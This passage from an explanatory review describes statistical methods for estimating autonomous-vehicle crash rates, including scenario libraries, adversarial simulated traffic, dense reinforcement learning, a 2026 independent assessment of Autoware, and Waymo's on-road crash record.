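where the sum runs over all 31 accelerations. In the made-up example, the tester would choose 3.4 twice as often as 4. Feng and colleagues proved that multiplying these choices together recovers the criticality of the whole drive, apart from a scaling factor. The tester can therefore sample from the library without ever writing it out.

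It remains to fill in the table. Because the surrogate always responds in the same way, an action leads to one definite next state, s′. The chance of a crash after the action equals the chance of a crash from s′, which is the sum of the Q values there. So

Q(s,u) = P(u|s) Σ Q(s′,u′)

The crash probability is known to be 1 once the gap is a metre or less, and 0 in a "safe" state, where even the hardest braking by the lead car would not cause a crash. Temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning, uses these known values to estimate the probability for the roughly 5,000 states in between. The program simulates a step, compares the two sides of the equation, and moves Q(s,u) a fraction of the way (such as a tenth) towards the right-hand side. Over many steps, the information about crashes spreads back to the states that lead to them. During training, the program sampled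 all accelerations equally often so that the rare ones were covered too.

Training took about three million steps and 20 minutes on an ordinary workstation. A table this small could also be computed by applying the equation repeatedly to every state, but learning from simulated steps extends more easily to problems with too many states to list.

In one state that Feng and colleagues gave as an illustration, the lead car is travelling at 38 metres per second and the test vehicle is 6 metres behind, closing at 2 metres per second. Under the library, the lead car is most likely to brake at −3.4 m/s², rather than at the maximum of −4 m/s². Harder braking would be more dangerous, but drivers do it less often. Accelerations above −3 m/s² have zero probability in the library, so the tester reaches them only through ε-greedy exploration.

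The test vehicle was the same as in the cut-in study. With ε = 0.1, 50 tests were enough to estimate its accident rate to within 20%, 375,000 times fewer than the 18.75 million the baseline needed. Feng and colleagues wrote that they knew of no existing method that could evaluate such high-dimensional cases. This claim seems too strong, since Zhao and colleagues' car-following study had up to 119 random accelerations, although it relied on the test vehicle's own equations.

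Feng and colleagues' Markov assumption was that the lead car's acceleration depends only on its current speed, not on what it was doing a second earlier. If drivers at some speed brake hard in one second out of every 1,000, the model gives three such seconds in a row a probability of roughly one in a billion. Real drivers who start braking hard often continue until they have slowed down, so long, hard braking is probably much more common on the road than in the model. The estimated accident rate may therefore be too low, and comparing it with a baseline built on the same assumption would not reveal the error.

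The definition of a safe state may also exclude some crashes. Zhao and colleagues found a dangerous pattern in which the lead car pulls away before braking hard. This pattern can begin in a state where immediate braking would be harmless. In the library, such a state marks the end of the danger, so a test would start there only through exploration.

### Why the savings range from 255 to 375,000

Feng and colleagues attributed the spread mainly to mismatch between the surrogate and the test vehicle, following their theorem on variance. But the saving also depends on how rare the event is, because rare events make the baseline slower. If p is the event rate and σ² is the variance of a single weighted test, the formula for the number of tests gives

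saving ≈ (1/p) ÷ (σ²/p²)

The first part measures rarity. The second is the relative variance of the library tests, which should be small if the surrogate matches well. Both can be calculated from the published numbers of tests. The cut-in study's 51 tests were for 30% precision, equivalent to about 115 tests at the 20% precision used in the other studies.

| Study | Implied event rate | Relative variance | Library tests for 20% precision | Saving |
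| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-in | 4.4 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 115 | 1,888 |
| Highway exit | 1.5 in 10,000 | 27 | 2,600 | 255 |
| Car-following | 5 in a million | 0.5 | 50 | 375,000 |

Mismatch between the surrogate and the test vehicle does explain the poor result for the highway exit. Missing the exit is about a third as likely as a cut-in accident, which should have made the saving in tests three times larger than in the cut-in case. But the saving was seven times smaller, because the relative variance was 23 times higher. Such a high variance is plausible, since the surrogate and the test vehicle chose their gaps by quite different rules.

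The saving for car-following was about 200 times larger than for the cut-in, but the accident was also nearly 90 times rarer, which leaves a factor of only about 2.3 that a better match could explain. The figure of 375,000 mostly reflects how slow the baseline was, so the number of library tests is a better guide to how well the method worked.

Feng and colleagues later tested the effect of mismatch more directly. In their adaptive study, they repeated the cut-in evaluation with the same data and test vehicle but deliberately chose a surrogate that resembled the vehicle less. The library grew to 342 scenarios, and the evaluation took 2,090 tests, instead of about 115, to reach 20% precision. They also raised ε from 0.05 to 0.1, so the comparison does not fully isolate the surrogate's effect, but it suggests that the choice of surrogate can change the number of tests by more than a factor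 of ten.

### Limits that Feng and colleagues acknowledged

Feng and colleagues listed this mismatch as the first limitation of the method and proposed updating the surrogate as test results come in. They added that a developer can avoid the problem by using a model of its own vehicle as the surrogate. An outside assessor usually can't do this, and even a developer's model may differ from the finished car.

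Another limitation is the need for large amounts of naturalistic driving data. Feng and colleagues expected such data to become easier to collect as sensors spread on cars and roadsides, and noted that companies such as Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye were already collecting it. Testers could use those companies' data only if the companies were willing to share it.

They left dense urban traffic, with perhaps hundreds of background vehicles, for future work. The car-following table shows why. On the same grid, a second background vehicle would add 115 possible gaps, 21 speeds and 31 accelerations, making the table about 75,000 times larger, with over 100 billion entries. Each further vehicle would multiply its size by about 75,000 again.

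## From scenario libraries to simulated traffic, 2020–2026

Feng, Liu and colleagues worked first on the mismatch between surrogate and vehicle, and then on traffic with many cars.

### Correcting the surrogate during the test

Their adaptive method, also from 2020, treats the surrogate as a first guess. Feng and colleagues defined the mismatch in each scenario as

f(x) = P(A|x) − P(S|x)

The function f is the vehicle's crash probability minus the surrogate's. If the surrogate always crashes in a cut-in and the vehicle never does, f is −1 and the library is wasting tests on that cut-in. In the reverse case, f is +1 and the library has probably missed a dangerous scenario. Each test reveals f for one of the 3,420 cut-ins, and the program has to infer the rest.

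It does this with Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for choosing experiments one at a time when only a limited number can be run. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar scenarios tend to have similar values, estimates f everywhere, with an uncertainty for each estimate. On its own, this model blurs the sharp boundary between crashing and not crashing, so Feng and colleagues added a classifier that estimates where surrogate and vehicle disagree. The program then chooses the next scenario mainly by how much its mismatch seems to add to the variance, which it approximates by P(x)²f(x)²/q(x), and gives some extra weight to scenarios the classifier is unsure about. After each test it updates the surrogate and the library.

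In the cut-in study, the vehicle went through 50 starting tests, about half from outside the library, and then 50 more that the program chose one by one. With the customised library, another 21 tests were enough to estimate the accident rate to within 20%. This made 121 tests in total, compared with 2,090 for the fixed library and 190,000 for simulated ordinary driving. Over 100 repeats, the average was 121.44 tests.

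The seventeenfold gain over the fixed library depends on the deliberately mismatched surrogate. With the better surrogate from the original cut-in study, only about 115 tests were enough for the same precision, which is about as good as adaptation. But an outside tester can't know in advance whether a surrogate is good, so adaptation is useful protection against a bad one. The number of learning tests is also fixed at 100, so the advantage grows when the tester wants more precision.

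The method has only been shown to work on a problem with two variables, and Feng and colleagues left open whether it works on larger ones. It also learns f from single runs, which would be less informative for a real vehicle whose results vary from run to run.

### From listed scenarios to continuous traffic

To build a scenario library, testers must divide driving into short, separate scenarios. But on a real highway, a car may spend an hour among hundreds of others, and one manoeuvre leads to the next. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced the library with continuous simulated traffic. They put the test vehicle among simulated drivers who normally behave like those in recorded traffic, and made a few of them more dangerous at selected moments. They called this a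 naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, or NADE.

The ordinary traffic comes from the same two Michigan datasets as the case studies. Once a second, each background vehicle changes lanes to the left or right or picks one of 31 accelerations, as often as recorded drivers did in similar positions. The program also applies the car-following rule from 2020 to each nearby vehicle, calculating the criticality V(u|s) of every manoeuvre u that the vehicle could make in the current state s. It then adds up V over each vehicle's possible manoeuvres. If every total is zero, the traffic carries on as normal. Otherwise the vehicle with the highest total becomes the "principal other vehicle", and the program changes the odds for that vehicle alone:

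q(u|s) = ε P(u|s) + (1−ε) V(u|s) / Σ V(u′|s)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a driver in the next lane has a one in 1,000 chance of cutting in during the next second, and that nothing else the driver might do is dangerous. With ε = 0.5, the chance of a cut-in rises to about one in two. If the driver cuts in, the weight of the drive is multiplied by about 0.002, and if not, by 2. If the drive ends in a crash, that crash counts as the product of all these factors.

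The ε term now samples from natural driving behaviour, as in Hesterberg's defensive mixture, instead of treating all unlisted scenarios as equally likely. Any manoeuvre that occurs in the simulated traffic can also occur in the test, so the estimate is unbiased relative to that traffic.

NADE avoids the huge multi-vehicle table by considering background vehicles one at a time. The surrogate predicts what the test vehicle might do next. The program then looks for combinations of manoeuvres that would put one car behind the other, such as a cut-in while the test vehicle stays in its lane. It looks up the danger of each combination in a car-following table like the one in the 2020 study.

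Altering only a few manoeuvres also helps to limit the variance of importance sampling, which can grow exponentially with the number of altered variables. Feng and colleagues proved that this growth depends only on the altered variables if those are independent of the rest, a condition that holds only roughly when drivers react to one another. They argued that altering a few variables is enough because most crashes involve few vehicles. Crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of US road deaths in 2018. In their simulations, the program altered about six manoeuvres per mile, less than 2% of those made near the test vehicle.

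They tested two simulated vehicles on 400-metre stretches of highway and estimated each accident rate to within 30%:

| Test vehicle | Ordinary simulated traffic | NADE | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard driver models | 43.9 million tests | 87,400 tests | about 500 times |
| Trained by deep reinforcement learning | 141 million tests | 23,200 tests | about 6,000 times |

These savings are approximate. When Feng and colleagues repeated the evaluation ten times at each of three values of ε, the second vehicle needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, well below the 23,200 in the main result. They suggested ε = 0.5 as a safe general choice.

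### Learning when to be dangerous

The weights become a problem on longer drives because they vary enormously. With ε = 0.5, each critical moment that passes without a dangerous manoeuvre doubles the weight. A 400-metre test contains one or two critical moments, but a 25-kilometre trip would contain about 100 at the same rate. With a 1% chance of a dangerous manoeuvre each time, 100 uneventful moments would multiply the weight by only 2.7. The best probability depends on the situation, and a neural network can learn it.

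Feng, Sun and colleagues trained such a network in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). The criticality formula still selected the vehicle and the dangerous manoeuvre, while the network set the probability of that manoeuvre between 0.1% and 99.9%. Its reward came directly from the variance formula, with a penalty for crashes that carry large weights.

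Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because crashes are rare. After each simulated drive, the algorithm adjusts the network according to the outcome and the choices that preceded it. Most of those choices had no effect on whether the car crashed. Their contributions to the adjustment average out to zero, but in any finite sample they add noise, which can hide the little the algorithm could learn from the few that did.

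Dense reinforcement learning removes uncritical states from the training data and joins up the critical ones. Feng and colleagues defined a state as uncritical if no available action changes the expected outcome. They proved that omitting these states does not change the average adjustment and never increases its variance. Under a further assumption, which they considered reasonable early in training, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of states that remain. In one demonstration, the network was trained to cause as many crashes as possible. The method learned successfully after discarding 99.3% of the time steps, while the ordinary algorithm, which used all the data, made no progress.

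They also guarded against underestimating crash rates. A network trained on data it generates itself can reduce the apparent variance by no longer generating the crashes that are hard to estimate. In their experiments, a network trained this way produced crash rates that were too low. They instead collected the training data under a fixed rule, with a 1% chance of the dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment.

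In simulation, estimating the crash rate on a two-lane highway to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips it took 1,800 instead of 1.7 million, and for a busy German roundabout 3,760 instead of 8.9 million. The highway environment also made testing a second vehicle about 1,000 times faster, without retraining.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car at two sites in Michigan, a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and the streets of Mcity, the university's purpose-built test site. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on an otherwise empty track while a simulator sent it the positions of virtual vehicles by radio. The simulator also tracked the real car so that the virtual vehicles could respond to it. Feng and colleagues reached 30% precision after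 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

These are the largest savings they reported, at over 100,000 times, but they come from an easier version of the problem. The full traffic models would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so Feng and colleagues substituted simplified ones. The car also had no need to detect the virtual vehicles with its sensors. The figure of about 1,000 from the simulations is a better guide to what the method can do in realistic traffic, and it is the one in the headline of Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). (The text of the same announcement promises a 99.99% reduction in miles, which would be 10,000 times.)

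This work keeps much of the 2020 method. The tester still multiplies exposure frequency by maneuver challenge, uses a surrogate to estimate the challenge, and corrects the result with importance weights. But the tester no longer searches for scenarios to build a library. Dangerous situations now develop during the drive, and the tester only has to recognise them when they appear.

### The case for independent testing

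In October 2026, Liu's group proposed using these methods for a public safety assessment, in one paper on the methodology and another on the results. (An earlier version, posted in May 2025, reported the same crash rate.) Liu and colleagues argued that a car can meet the existing standards for parts and safety features and still drive badly, because those standards don't cover what they called "behavioral safety", the absence of unreasonable risk from the way an automated vehicle responds to and interacts with traffic. This includes staying out of other drivers' blind spots and not braking so hard that the car behind runs into it.

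Liu and his colleagues wanted a third party to do the testing because developers publish little about their procedures and the public does not trust the cars. In a survey they cite, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in one. An outside assessor can also apply the same test to every vehicle without seeing its software. The argument for independence seems strong, but Liu's group has an interest in the outcome because Liu has directed Mcity, where such tests could take place.

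One of the proposal's two parts, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving licence test. The assessor picks a skill, such as responding to a cut-in, and sorts possible cases by how hard the vehicle would have to brake, compared with human drivers in recorded traffic. The vehicle then faces cases across the range of difficulty, weighted toward the harder ones, and must avoid a collision in every one.

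This test does not use importance sampling or produce a crash rate. Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to a pass, but this assumes that a vehicle which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The confidence level is therefore more a measure of how well the cases cover the possibilities than of how likely the vehicle is to fail.

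The Driving Intelligence Test is the part that retains importance sampling. It places the vehicle in NADE-style traffic for whole trips and estimates crashes per mile. Liu and colleagues describe sampling from a mixture of natural and dangerous behaviour, but their published formula omits the natural part. They also give ε as 3,000 and say that this follows the 2021 study, which used values from 0.1 to 0.5. Taken literally, the formula gives probabilities that add up to 3,000 instead of one. The software presumably uses a more sensible formula, but a reader could not reproduce the test from the published one.

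### What the 2026 assessment found

Liu and colleagues applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity. It passed 6 of the 14 competencies:

| Passed | Failed, with share of runs ending in a collision |
| --- | --- |
| Cut-in | Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk (79%) |
| Following another car | Oncoming car drifting into the lane (71%) |
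| Car drifting in from the next lane | Another car turning left (56%) |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | Car merging into a roundabout (46%) |
| Stopped car partly blocking the lane | Making a right turn (32%) |
| Traffic light | Merging into a roundabout (7%) |
| | Another car turning right (3%) |
| | Making an unprotected left turn (3%) |

A single collision is enough to fail, so the unprotected left turn and the pedestrian crossing get the same result, although their collision rates are very different. Some passes also reflect excessive caution. In 79% of cut-in runs, Autoware's initial response was in the most cautious of five categories.

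For the Driving Intelligence Test, Liu and colleagues needed simulated human drivers who crash about as often as real ones. They gave each driver a small chance of briefly failing to notice a neighbouring vehicle, then adjusted the rates of different errors to match crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because they had tuned the error rates to crash records, the close match is not an independent prediction, and it doesn't show whether people would behave the same way around an automated car.

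Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The human figure may leave out many minor crashes, but including them would hardly close the gap. Because Autoware crashed so often, it is also an easy test of the method's speed. Ordinary simulation could estimate its crash rate to within 20% in roughly 32,000 miles, but would need about 32 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver.

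The laps also exposed faults in Autoware. It sometimes froze in a small roundabout after replanning its path around a car that had edged in. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a tester working from a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the bug after Liu's group reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic signals.

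The track tests demonstrated feasibility but produced no crash rates. A Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 faced a robotic platform carrying a dummy car and another carrying a dummy child. It passed all ten cases, five for each of two competencies. The simulated tests of Autoware had used 99 cases for one of these competencies and 33 for the other. A Lincoln running Autoware drove several laps among virtual traffic and had several kinds of crash, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light.

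Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their Autoware tests bypassed perception by giving the software the exact positions of other road users. The tests therefore evaluated the software's decisions and could not reveal a failure to see a pedestrian. They also described realistic human behaviour over long periods as an unsolved problem. The traffic-light test was their only check on compliance with traffic law, and they left effects on congestion for later work.

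### Other approaches and the record on the road

Other developers and researchers have taken different approaches. Liu and colleagues consider the existing functional safety standards too focused on the vehicle, but they report that the developer Aurora based its behavioural safety processes on them in 2025. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, also from 2025, generates adversarial traffic at chosen levels of difficulty around a driving system that also learns. At a low level, the other vehicles change speed smoothly and hardly disturb the car. This kind of difficulty score corresponds to maneuver challenge. It can rank scenarios, but it can't provide a crash rate without an exposure frequency.

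Meanwhile, some automated vehicles have driven far enough for researchers to count their crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's driverless cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 10 injury crashes involving other vehicles at intersections, compared with 262 for its human benchmark.

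A record like this includes everything that the simulations leave out, such as real sensors, weather and people. But it is available only after the public has shared the road with the cars, and it covers only past software and streets. It also depends on companies publishing their driverless mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies do not. An estimate made before deployment could cover a new vehicle or a software update, if the simulated traffic is realistic enough.

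Fleet records are also still limited by how rarely crashes occur. Waymo's 64 crashes are enough to estimate its overall crash rate to within about 25%. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among its driverless cars in 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one over that distance.
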